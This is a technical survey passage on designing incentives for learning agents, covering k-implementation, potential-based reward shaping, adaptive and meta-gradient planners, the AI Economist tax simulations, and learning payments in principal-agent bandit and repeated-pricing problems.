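In *K-Implementation* (2011, first version 2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz asked how little such a designer has to pay. Their designer sees the agents' actions, and the agents trust it to keep its promises. It can make payments but cannot charge anyone or forbid any action. The agents need only avoid *dominated* strategies, which are those for which some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A *k-implementation* is a set of promised payments that leaves the agents with only the desired strategies and costs the designer at most k when they follow them.

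Let z be the combination of actions that the designer wants. The lowest possible cost is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

To find the minimum cost of making z dominant for everyone, the designer takes the most each agent could gain by leaving z while the others follow it, and adds up these gains. The designer must pay at least this much, because an agent whose partners all follow z will follow it too only if the bonus covers the gain from leaving. It doesn't have to pay more, because its other promises apply only when somebody else has left z. Once z is dominant for everyone, that doesn't happen, so the designer can promise as much as it likes for those cases.

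In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 3 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. The table shows one agent's reward with the cheapest promised payments added.

| Game | Agent's action | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
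|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Hunt the stag | 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Stag hunt | Hunt hares | 2 | 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer pays 1 to each agent, or 2 in total, because each could otherwise gain 4 − 3 = 1 by defecting on a cooperator. In the stag hunt, the designer promises 2 to a hunter who goes after the stag alone. Both then hunt the stag, so neither is alone and the designer pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cost is zero exactly when z is already a Nash equilibrium.

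Their proof defines the unused promises a little too loosely, allowing any extra amounts that are never negative and are positive in at least one case. A promise of 0.5 in the stag hunt would qualify, but a lone stag hunter would then get 0.5 when hunting hares would have brought 1. In every case, the promise has to be large enough to offset what the agent could gain by deviating. The formula stays the same, because these larger promises are never paid either.

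The city wants driver 1 on the ring road and driver 2's van on the bridge, for a total of 12 instead of 9. Driver 1 would gain 4 − 2 = 2 by joining the van on the bridge, and driver 2 would gain nothing by leaving it. So the city can get the best outcome by offering driver 1 a payment of 2 and promising payments in the other cases, which it will never have to make.

The designer can also use promises to select one of several equilibria. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and one alone on the slow server gets 4. If they share a server, each gets half as much. The designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then always prefers the fast server and agent 2 the slow one, so neither payment comes due.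 If this seems unfair to agent 2, the designer can toss a coin to decide which agent to recommend the fast server to, recommend the slow one to the other, and promise a large sum to an agent who obeys when the other doesn't. Each agent then gets 5 on average, and the designer still pays nothing.

If the designer would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is much harder. Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that this problem is NP-hard, but later researchers found a mistake in it. The mistake did not affect the formula for a single outcome. Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, gave new proofs that the problem is NP-complete. With two agents, their result assumes that an agent also rejects a strategy if a random mixture of the agent's other strategies dominates it.

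### Private types and collusion

A large enough payment can bring about any outcome when the designer knows the rewards, but sometimes no payment can when the agents' types are private. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an agent chooses between U and D. Against one of the other agent's actions, the first type gets 0 from U and 7 from D, and the second type gets 5 from U and 4 from D. The designer wants the first type to choose U and the second to choose D, but sees only the action and so must offer both types the same bonuses, x for U and y for D. The first type will choose U only if x exceeds y by at least 7, and the second will choose D only if y exceeds x by at least 1, so no bonuses work for both. The same kind of conflict gave rise to weak monotonicity in the scheduling problem.

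A VCG auction is a useful exception. With 20 items, each bidder has over a million combinations to value. An interested party may want the bidders to treat the items as four lots of five, which leaves only 16 combinations. It doesn't run the auction or know the bidders' values, but it can promise each bidder a large payment if that bidder keeps to the lots and another bidder doesn't. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that reporting honest values for the lots is then a dominant strategy, provided that the auction never gives a bidder items that add nothing to its reported value. When all the bidders follow this strategy, they all keep to the lots, so the interested party again pays nothing.

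Such promises are risky if agents can collude. If both agents in the server example choose the fast server, they get 3 each plus the promised 10, a total of 16, compared with 10 if they behave as intended. Promises of 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would have been enough, and the agents could then collect at most 8 in total by sharing a server. Monderer and Tennenholtz also warn that a fault in the system could trigger a payment the designer never expected to make.

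### Added rewards that leave equilibria unchanged

A designer may also want to add rewards that help agents learn without changing what is best for them, but an obvious bonus can easily change that too. Devlin and colleagues recall an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for every moment it stayed upright, and it learned to ride in circles.

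*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. Over a whole episode from s₀ to s_T, the intermediate potentials cancel:

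Σₜ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so the agent can't affect it, just as an agent can't affect the free term in a Groves mechanism. With γ = 1, a cyclist who moves from a potential of 2 to one of 5 gains 3, then loses 3 on riding back.

This guarantee requires the designer to use the agent's discount factor and to give the last state of every episode a potential of zero. If the potentials change during learning, the designer must also charge the agent the same potential for leaving a state that it credited for entering it. Matching the discount factor is easy for a programmer but harder for a designer whose agents belong to others. If the designer assumes γ = 1 but the agent's discount factor is 0.9, the agent values a gain of 3 followed by a loss of 3 at 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, so it has a reason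 to ride back and forth.

With several agents, shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, but it can change which one the agents reach and how quickly. In the single-step version of the beach problem described earlier, Devlin and colleagues added a potential that steered each agent toward roughly the right stretch of beach. Agents with difference rewards settled 23.8 times faster with this potential than without it, but someone who knew a good arrangement had to write it by hand. Shaping can't make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma, since mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Making it one requires a payment or penalty that depends on what the agents do.

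### A planner that looks one step ahead

Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer knows the game and works out the payments in advance. The planner in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) learns what to pay while the agents are learning, and it can also impose penalties. Its objective is V, the sum of the agents' original rewards.

A planner with unlimited money could pay each agent the sum of everyone else's rewards. This is the Groves payment with hᵢ = 0, and it makes every agent want what the planner wants. It would cost 6 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, three times the minimum.

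The planner can't easily learn a cheaper scheme by trial and error, because its payments don't affect V in the round when it makes them. They change what the agents learn, and V changes later. Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planner predict each agent's next learning step. Let θᵢ be the numbers that determine agent i's behaviour, θₚ those that determine the planner's payments, and Vᵢᵖ the expected payment to agent i. Each agent improves its total reward by a small step of size ηᵢ along the gradient:

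Δθᵢ = ηᵢ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ).

After these steps, the system objective is approximately

V(θ + Δθ) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ∇ᵢV.

The planner changes θₚ in the direction that raises this quantity. Only the payments depend on θₚ, so the original rewards Vᵢ drop out of the derivative, leaving

Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ(∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ∇ᵢV.

For each agent, the planner multiplies the effect of its payments on what the agent learns by the effect of the agent's behaviour on V.

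Suppose the agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probabilities c₁ and c₂ and adjust these probabilities directly. Agent 1's expected reward is 1 − c₁ + 3c₂, so cooperating costs it 1 and gives its partner 3. The sum for both agents is V = 2 + 2c₁ + 2c₂. If the planner pays b for each act of cooperation, agent 1's reward changes with c₁ at the rate b − 1. Raising b by 1 raises this rate by 1, and V rises by 2 for each unit of c₁. Each agent therefore contributes 1 × 2 to the planner's update, and with equal step sizes η,

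Δb = 4ηₚη.

The bonus rises steadily, and the agents learn to defect until it passes 1, after which they learn to cooperate. This threshold equals the payment per agent in the k-implementation formula. Nothing in this update stops the bonus from rising further, so Baumann and colleagues subtract a penalty for the size of the payments.

They tested the planner on the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, an agent gets 3.5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for cooperating with a defector and 1 for mutual defection. The agents began by cooperating a quarter of the time. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate after 4,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs. The third column of figures gives this probability after another 4,000 episodes with the planner switched off.

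| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching off | Planner can only redistribute | Planner estimates the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 91.4% | 61.3% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 98.9% | 52.2% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 69.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation survived without the planner only in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium. A hunter whose partner hunts the stag with probability q expects 3q from the stag and 1 + q from hares, so the stag is better when q is above ½. The planner has to raise q above ½ for both hunters and can then stop its payments. In the other two games, an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator, so the incentive to defect returns as soon as the payments stop.

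Even there, the payments shrank over time. The planner rewarded cooperation at first, then punished defection instead once cooperation was common. If agents cooperate 99 per cent of the time, a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating averages 1.485 per agent per round, while a penalty of 1.5 for defecting averages 0.015. Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer has to pay 2 in the prisoner's dilemma because it can't threaten agents with penalties.

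Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution worked badly in the stag hunt because it can't make mutual cooperation more attractive. But taking 1.5 from a lone hare hunter and giving it to the lone stag hunter would make hunting the stag dominant, so a solution existed. The standard deviation between runs was 45.3 percentage points, as one would expect if about seven runs succeeded almost completely and three failed. The planner probably failed to find the solution in those three.

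The last column gives the results when the planner had to estimate from play how each agent's behaviour affected everyone's rewards. In the other experiments, it could compute this exactly. With estimates, the planner added more reward but achieved less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average added reward per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

### Searching in a simulation

A designer who doesn't know how the agents learn may still be able to predict how they will eventually behave. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) test incentives on simulated agents. In an inner loop, the agents learn with a given set of incentives until their behaviour settles. An outer loop records the value of the system objective and chooses the next set using *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method for trials that are slow to run.

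The designer has to know the agents' goals, such as getting to work quickly, or approximate them well. The guarantees also require a *Markov potential game*, in which a single function rises and falls with the reward of whichever agent changes its behaviour. (This potential is different from the one in shaping.) Many congestion problems have this form, which ensures that the simulated agents can settle into stable behaviour. Mguni and colleagues' method can include a cost for the payments in the objective, or require that the designer pay out no more than it collects.

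In a model of part of London's road network with eight junctions and 13 roads, the search took 150 rounds to find tolls on three roads that reduced congestion. In another test, 2,000 agents wanted to be near a popular place but away from crowds, and the incentives made them spread out almost exactly as the designer wanted. Both tests used simulated agents, and real London drivers may respond differently.

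The same search can also choose a shaping potential. The incentives then do not change the equilibria, and the designer looks for the potential that leads the agents to the best equilibrium.

### Learning through the agents' updates

Running the agents to the end for every set of incentives is slow. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the incentives after every learning step, as Baumann and colleagues did, but in more complicated environments. Each round has three parts:

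1. The agents act, receive their own rewards plus the incentives, and update their behaviour.
2. The updated agents act again, and the designer measures the system objective.
3. The designer works backwards through the agents' updates to calculate how different incentives would have changed that result.

In symbols, if η stands for the numbers that determine the incentives and θ̂ᵢ for agent i's behaviour after its update, the designer follows the *meta-gradient*

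∇_η J = Σᵢ (∇_η θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ∇_θ̂ᵢ J,

less the gradient of the cost of the incentives, where J is the designer's expected return. This has the same two factors as Baumann and colleagues' update. The main difference is that Yang and colleagues measure the second factor on fresh experience from the updated agents.

One test was a game called Escape Room. An agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best result is three escapes (30), minus 2 for the lever and slightly more than 2 for the incentives, or about 26. The meta-gradient method reached this, paying the lever-pullers just over 1 each and learning to pay the others nothing. It also reached the best result of about 40 with ten agents and five needed at the lever.

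A designer that learned by ordinary trial and error failed in seven of eight runs. The incentives it offered in one episode had no effect on that episode's score, so it credited the wrong choices. The one successful run used the random seed on which Yang and colleagues had tuned the method. They also report that Baumann and colleagues' planner became numerically unstable in Escape Room, so its success in matrix games did not carry over.

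### Taxes in a simulated economy

The best-known test of a learning planner is the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. Simulated workers with different skills collect materials, trade them and build houses for money. A planner sets income tax rates, and the workers and the planner learn at the same time. Each worker maximises a reward that rises with after-tax income and falls with effort, while the planner maximises a measure of social welfare.

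According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore varied the tax rates during training so that workers learned to respond to many different rates. They also trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum rate. For a simplified one-step economy, Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax in 2001, and the AI Economist's rates matched the formula's rates to within statistical noise.

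The full economy has no known best tax, so the result there depends on comparisons with other tax policies. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the main parts of the AI Economist and compared it with their own method and with US federal tax rates. They measured welfare as total income multiplied by a measure of equality. When taxes were introduced gradually during training, as Zheng and colleagues recommended, the rebuilt planner passed through periods of high welfare but, unlike the original, did not end up above the federal rates. Yang and colleagues suspect that the gradual introduction of taxes is hard to tune. Their result weakens the original claim but does not refute it, because they worked from the published description, used a smaller map and ran each method four times.

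Their method beat both alternatives when the workers started from scratch. Its taxes led to less equality than the federal rates but more trade and building, and even the least skilled workers had higher incomes. With gradual training, one of the method's four runs collapsed late in the run.

One run shows how early results can mislead a planner. After 1,300 episodes, the planner had found that heavy taxes on skilled workers made incomes nearly equal. Its score was high because the workers had not yet adjusted. They then learned that work no longer paid, and activity fell to its lowest point at around episode 8,900. Output recovered after the planner changed its policy, but such a fall would be costly in a real economy.

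Researchers have since reused the AI Economist more often than they have retested it. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) adapts it as a baseline for other simulated economies, where the planner acts once per episode and its reward is the welfare of the whole episode. *TaxAgent* (2025) simulates workers with language models instead of fixed rules, to make them respond to taxes more like people do. Because both papers change the economy or the workers, neither can show why Yang and colleagues got a different result.

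Other recent papers study learned incentives in new settings. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports that a hybrid of incentives reduced the number of simulated communities that collapsed after using up a shared resource. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), agents pay one another without a planner while the underlying rewards change over time.

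### Budgets for agents that learn

A promised payment that never has to be made works on agents who can reason about it, but agents who learn from experience may need to receive payments for a while first. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) calculates how large a budget this requires. A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose average reward eventually comes as close as desired to what its best single strategy would have earned. A mediator watches such learners play the same game for T rounds and tries to move them to a chosen equilibrium with payments that are never negative.

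The mediator can't guarantee success with a total budget that stays fixed as T grows. A learner with more rounds ahead can take longer to change its behaviour and still have no regret in the end, and the mediator must keep paying until the behaviour changes. But the budget can grow more slowly than T. If it grows as √T, for example, the mediator spends 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. The average payment shrinks towards zero, which is also the price Monderer and Tennenholtz found for an equilibrium among agents who avoid dominated strategies.

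The payments the mediator needs also depend on what it can see. In a game with several moves, it may see only the moves the players made, not what they would have done at points the game never reached. A fixed limit on the payment per round is then too low in general, but the mediator can still succeed if the limit can grow with T. A fixed limit is enough in games where everyone moves once, such as the stag hunt.

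### Wrong models and predictable planners

All these methods rely on a model of how the agents respond. Baumann and colleagues assume that every agent takes small steps along its gradient, and Yang and colleagues assume that the designer has access to the agents' internal parameters. Both groups suggest estimating the parameters from the agents' actions, but neither tested this in the experiments described here. Mguni and colleagues' designer needs to know only the agents' goals, but their method assumes that the real agents settle into the same behavior as the simulated ones.

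If Baumann and colleagues' planner misjudges the size of an agent's learning steps, it gives that agent too much or too little weight, but the contribution still has the right sign. The problem is more serious if an agent doesn't follow its immediate gradient at all.

Newer methods correct the model as they go. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner sets incentives at the start of each season, sees a noisy record of what the agents did, and uses it to set the next season's incentives. The method applies to systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), the planner has to learn the agents' types while steering them. The paper assumes that each agent gives its best response to the current incentive, a model it calls "idealized".

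Agents that understand a planner can take advantage of it. In the AI Economist, highly skilled workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 10 coins earned in a period and 10 per cent on the rest. A worker who earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 coins in tax, while one who earns all 20 in one period pays 6. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the top bracket had the lowest rate, which could reward the same kind of income shifting.

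Agents can also exploit a planner that reacts to their behaviour. Suppose a planner in the prisoner's dilemma charges 1.5 for defecting and, after any round in which someone defected, pays 2 for cooperating. With a partner that always cooperates, an agent that looks only at the current round will always cooperate too, and gets 3 per round. But an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 when it defects and 3 + 2 = 5 when it cooperates, an average of 3.75. Baumann and colleagues' learners couldn't have learned to alternate, because each could adjust only its probability of cooperating.

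Yang and colleagues argue that truthfulness doesn't generally apply to simulations like theirs, where everyone may know the rewards and the incentives themselves keep changing what the agents prefer. That is reasonable for agents inside a simulation, but an owner whose program faces a real planner has private interests, and may gain by making the program seem to need larger payments than it does. The planner could remove this temptation by committing to its payments in advance, as Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer does, but it would then have to know the right payments before seeing how anyone responds to them.

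## Can a designer learn the right incentives from behaviour alone?

The payments in the previous section were based on rewards that the designer knew or could approximate, and the methods for learning a prior relied on honest reports. A designer who has neither can only make offers and watch what the agent does. For example, a city learns a little about drivers when it charges a $9 toll. A driver who pays shows that the trip was worth at least $9 more than the best alternative, and a driver who stays at home shows that it was worth less than that.

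### What choices reveal

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B every day, and A is worth 0.37 more to it than B. Its rewards might be 0.37 and 0, or 1 and 0.63. The designer cannot tell these apart, whatever incentives it offers, because adding the same amount to both rewards never changes which is higher. Choices therefore reveal the differences between rewards but not their levels. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) set the reward of one action to zero and estimate the others relative to it.

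Without payments, a designer can't tell from choices alone how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. An agent that always picks A may prefer it to B by 0.01 or by 10, or may be indifferent and pick A out of habit. If the designer offers a payment p for choosing B, the agent's response shows whether the difference in value between A and B is above or below p. A designer who knows that this difference is between 0 and 1 can halve the range with each offer.

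| Payment offered for B | Agent's choice | The gap must be between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | A | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | B | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | A | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 0.34375 | A | 0.34375 and 0.375 |

Ten offers narrow the range to less than 0.001. But the designer could stop after five and pay 0.375 for B from then on, which is only 0.005 more than necessary. The designer never has to learn what either action is worth on its own.

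Levels matter for individual rationality, but the designer can measure what it needs if staying out is one of the agent's options.

A designer can learn less about an agent's reward function from its behaviour when the agent makes a series of decisions than when it makes only one. Two agents with the same discount factor whose rewards differ only by potential-based shaping will respond in the same way to every bonus, so the designer can't tell them apart with any series of offers. This doesn't matter if the designer only wants to change their behaviour, since the same bonus works on both.

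### Teaching a policy

Zhang, Chen and Parkes's work on environment design, introduced in the first section, extends the search to agents with many options. In *policy teaching*, a case of this problem, the agent acts in a Markov decision process, and an interested party adds limited rewards to get the agent to follow a policy the party wants. The party assumes that the agent does what is best under the current rewards, without considering how its response might affect later offers.

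Suppose a teacher wants a pupil to read, but the pupil can instead practise the piano or play outside. The pupil likes playing outside more than reading by x, and more than the piano by y, where both numbers are between 0 and 1. The teacher offers gold stars worth 0.5 for either reading or the piano, and the pupil chooses the piano. The teacher now knows that y is at most 0.5, because otherwise the pupil would have gone outside, and that y is at most x, because otherwise the pupil would have read. Only 37.5 per cent of the possible pairs (x, y) meet both conditions.

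The teacher then picks a pair from the middle of the remaining region and makes an offer that would persuade a pupil with those preferences to read. If the pupil still doesn't read, that rules out the pair and many others. When the teacher picks the region's centre of gravity, each failure leaves at most 63 per cent of the region, so ten failures leave about 1 per cent. Zhang, Chen and Parkes give conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the precision required. The teacher can also stop early if no offer the teacher can make would work for any of the remaining pairs.

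### Learning what to pay for

Unlike the teacher, who knows which behaviour is wanted, a designer may also have to learn what each of the agent's actions is worth to the designer. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) treats this as a version of the *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round, the designer offers payments for the agent's actions, and the agent takes the action whose reward plus payment is highest. The designer sees the agent's action and what the designer gained from it, but never the agent's reward.

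*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) solves the two learning problems one after the other. It assumes that the agent knows its own rewards, which are fixed numbers between 0 and 1, and considers only the current round. The designer first uses binary search to find the smallest payment that gets the agent to choose each action. This takes about log₂ T offers per action, where T is the total number of rounds, so with ten actions and a million rounds it takes about 200 offers. The designer then adds 1/T to each payment to avoid ties and runs a standard bandit method that treats each action's payment as a cost.

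The table gives an example with three actions.

| Action | Agent's reward | Designer's average reward | Smallest payment | Designer's net reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The designer does best by paying for B, which also has the highest total reward. The smallest payment leaves the agent with exactly what it would have had anyway, 0.90 here, and the designer keeps the rest. In general, then, a selfish designer who knows the smallest payments will choose the action with the highest total reward.

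Scheid and colleagues measure the designer's *regret*, the total shortfall compared with a designer who knew the best action and payment from the start. With K actions over T rounds, regret grows roughly as √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. A designer who already knew the right payments would still face an ordinary bandit problem, where no method can guarantee slower growth than √(KT). Not knowing the agent's rewards therefore adds very little to the designer's regret, as long as the agent is short-sighted. They also extend the method to actions that change from round to round, if a known list of features describes each one.

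### An agent that expects future offers

An agent that looks ahead can easily mislead this kind of search. Suppose the agent with a gap of 0.37 refuses the first offer of 0.5 for B, giving up 0.13 in that round. The designer concludes that the gap is above 0.5, offers 0.75, then 0.625, and never goes below 0.5. The agent accepts all the later offers and gains at least 0.13 in every round. If it had been honest, its gain would soon have shrunk to almost nothing.

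The best-known results on this problem concern a seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) takes its example from online advertising, where an exchange may sell thousands of advertising spaces a day to the same advertiser. Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the seller's revenue depends only on the reserve price. The seller announces a method for setting prices, and the buyer picks the best response to it over the whole series.

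A buyer who values each space at 1 could refuse every price above 0.05. A standard bandit method would then learn to charge at most 0.05. The seller would have low regret by the usual measure, since higher prices never produced a sale. Amin and colleagues instead compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, and call the difference *strategic regret*.

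They prove that strategic regret depends on the buyer's patience. If γₜ is the weight that the buyer gives to its gains in round t, its effective horizon is

T_γ = Σₜ γₜ.

For every pricing method, some buyer makes the seller's strategic regret at least T_γ/12. If the buyer cares equally about all rounds, T_γ = T, so the seller loses at least 1/12 per round on average, however long the series lasts.

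The proof resembles that of the revelation principle. A buyer with one value can always behave like a buyer with another, so the whole series of prices works like a single truthful mechanism in which the buyer reports a value once. Such a mechanism cannot collect close to the full value from every buyer. In the earlier example, where one buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the value averages 0.5 but the seller can earn only 0.25. The seller must therefore lose at least 0.25 for at least one value. Amin and colleagues use a smaller constant, which they describe as loose.

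The seller can still learn what the buyer wants. If it picks every price at random and ignores the buyer's answers, the buyer has no reason to lie, and the answers soon reveal the buyer's values. But the seller can't profit from this knowledge when the buyer is fully patient. Once prices depend on past answers, the buyer will change its answers, and the seller earns no more than if it treated each round as the only one.

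### What restores learning

Learning becomes useful again if the buyer is less patient than the seller. Advertisers often are. For example, an advertisement for a film is worth little long after the film's release. The seller can then make lying hurt the buyer now and benefit them only later.

Amin and colleagues' simplest method starts with a price of 1 and lowers it slightly after each refusal. With 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1 per cent, so a buyer who wants a price of 0.5 has to go without the item for 70 rounds. If the buyer's value is fixed and γₜ = γᵗ⁻¹, strategic regret is at most of order T_γ√T. The seller's average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, if the buyer's effective horizon, T_γ, stays fixed.

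But a slowly falling price also wastes time on honest buyers. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, prove that any method in which prices only fall until the first sale has a regret of about ¼√T or more against some honest buyer. They return to faster searches, such as halving, with one change: after a refusal, the seller repeats the same price for r rounds before lowering it. A buyer with value v will then refuse a price p only if

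v − p < γʳ(δₗ + γδᵣ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γʳ)],

where δₗ is the most that the price could later fall after a refusal, and δᵣ is how much it rises after a sale.

Suppose the first price is 0.5 and a sale raises it to 0.75, so δₗ is at most 0.5 and δᵣ is 0.25. With γ = 0.9 and r = 50, the right side is about 0.04. Only buyers with values below 0.54 would refuse, so a buyer who refuses values the item at most slightly above the price. If γ is 0.99, the seller needs about 750 repetitions for a similar guarantee. With a suitable r and a fast search, Mohri and Muñoz Medina bring the regret to within a factor of about log T of the lower bound.

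Another approach separates learning from selling. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes a two-phase method for a buyer who is much less patient than the seller. Prices in the first phase are random, so a buyer who lies risks losing a good purchase and can benefit from the lie only in the second phase.

In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) delay the designer's reaction so that the agent behaves almost as if it were short-sighted. If the agent's discount factor γ is 0.9 and its behaviour affects its offers only 100 rounds later, the agent values everything it could gain from those later offers at less than 0.0003 of the largest possible gain in one round. The designer's regret grows roughly as √T, even though the designer sees neither the agent's actions nor its rewards. However, the agent in this model reports a type in each round, and the designer uses these reports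 to estimate the agent's reward functions, so the result doesn't cover an agent that reports nothing.

As Amin and colleagues point out, a designer who meets a new agent in every round avoids the problem, because an agent that never returns gains nothing from lower prices later. But the agents then have to be similar enough for the designer to learn about the next one from the choices of the last.

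### Agents that are still learning

An agent may refuse a good offer because it doesn't yet know its own rewards. Halving works badly when agents make such mistakes. If the agent with a gap of 0.37 refuses 0.6 by mistake, the designer rules out every gap below 0.6 and never returns to the right range.

Dogan and colleagues allow for mistakes by looking for the rewards that come closest to explaining all the choices so far. Let sₐ be the estimated reward of action a relative to the first action, and πₐ the payment offered for it. If the agent chose action c, the estimate's error in that round is

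maxₐ (sₐ + πₐ) − (s_c + π_c).

The error is zero if c was the best choice according to the estimate. Otherwise, it is the amount the agent seems to have given up by choosing c. The designer finds the estimate with the smallest total error by solving a linear program.

Suppose the agent refused payments of 0.3 and 0.35 for B, accepted 0.38 and 0.4, and then refused 0.6 by mistake. No gap fits all five choices. Any gap between 0.38 and 0.4 gives the minimum total error of 0.22, so one large mistake moves the estimate only slightly from the true gap of 0.37.

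The designer has to keep experimenting to improve the estimate. In Dogan and colleagues' *epsilon-greedy* algorithm, the designer offers random payments with a probability that falls over time. In the other rounds, the designer picks the action that looks most profitable and offers the smallest payment it estimates is needed, plus a safety margin. The agent can use any learning method, as long as its probability of choosing a wrong action in round t eventually stays below k√(log 2t)/√t for some constant k. With k = 1, this limit is about 3 per cent in round 10,000.

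Ignoring logarithmic factors, the designer's regret then grows as T^(11/12), only a little slower than T itself. The safety margin causes most of the regret because it shrinks roughly as t^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) improves this bound to about √T for the same agent. It also studies an agent that knows only the average reward it has received from each action so far. The payment needed to make this agent switch actions changes as its averages change. A single new result can shift an average over ten trials by up to 0.09, but an average over 1,000 trials by only 0.001. The method therefore sometimes pays the agent to take actions already found to be bad, which makes their averages steadier and later searches for the right payment easier.

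The table compares the bounds for a fixed number of actions. The last column gives each bound divided by T, for T = 1,000,000 rounds, without constants or logarithmic factors. It shows how fast the bounds shrink but does not estimate a designer's actual losses.

| Method | How the agent chooses | Regret grows as | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheid and colleagues | Knows its rewards and makes no mistakes | √T | 0.001 |
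| Dogan and colleagues | Usually makes the truly best choice, with ever rarer mistakes | T^(11/12) | 0.32 |
| Liu and Ratliff | As in the row above | √T | 0.001 |
| Liu and Ratliff | Follows its own averages | √T | 0.001 |
| Liu and Ratliff | Follows its own averages but sometimes experiments | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |

When an agent chooses the option that has given it the highest average reward so far, its choices reveal what it currently believes about its rewards. The designer needs to know these beliefs to set the payment. But they may mislead a designer who also cares about the agent's welfare, because an agent that had one bad experience with B may keep avoiding it even if B is usually better for it.

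Agents that use no-regret methods raise another difficulty, because they respond to the whole history of offers. Suppose an agent chooses whichever action would have earned the most so far. After 100 rounds with a payment of 0.5 for B, B is ahead by 100 × 0.13 = 13. If the designer then lowers the payment to 0.25, B's lead shrinks by only 0.12 per round, so the agent keeps choosing B for another 108 rounds. A designer who stopped watching before then would wrongly conclude that 0.25 was enough.

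Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, solve this by having the designer continually adjust payments to counter the agent's choices. With two actions, A and B, the designer starts by paying 1 for either. Whenever the agent plays A, the designer moves a small amount from A's payment to B's, and whenever it plays B, the designer moves the same amount back. The payments settle around the point where the agent is indifferent, with the payment for B 0.37 higher than for A. The designer uses the average difference between the payments to estimate the gap between the agent's own rewards for the two actions.

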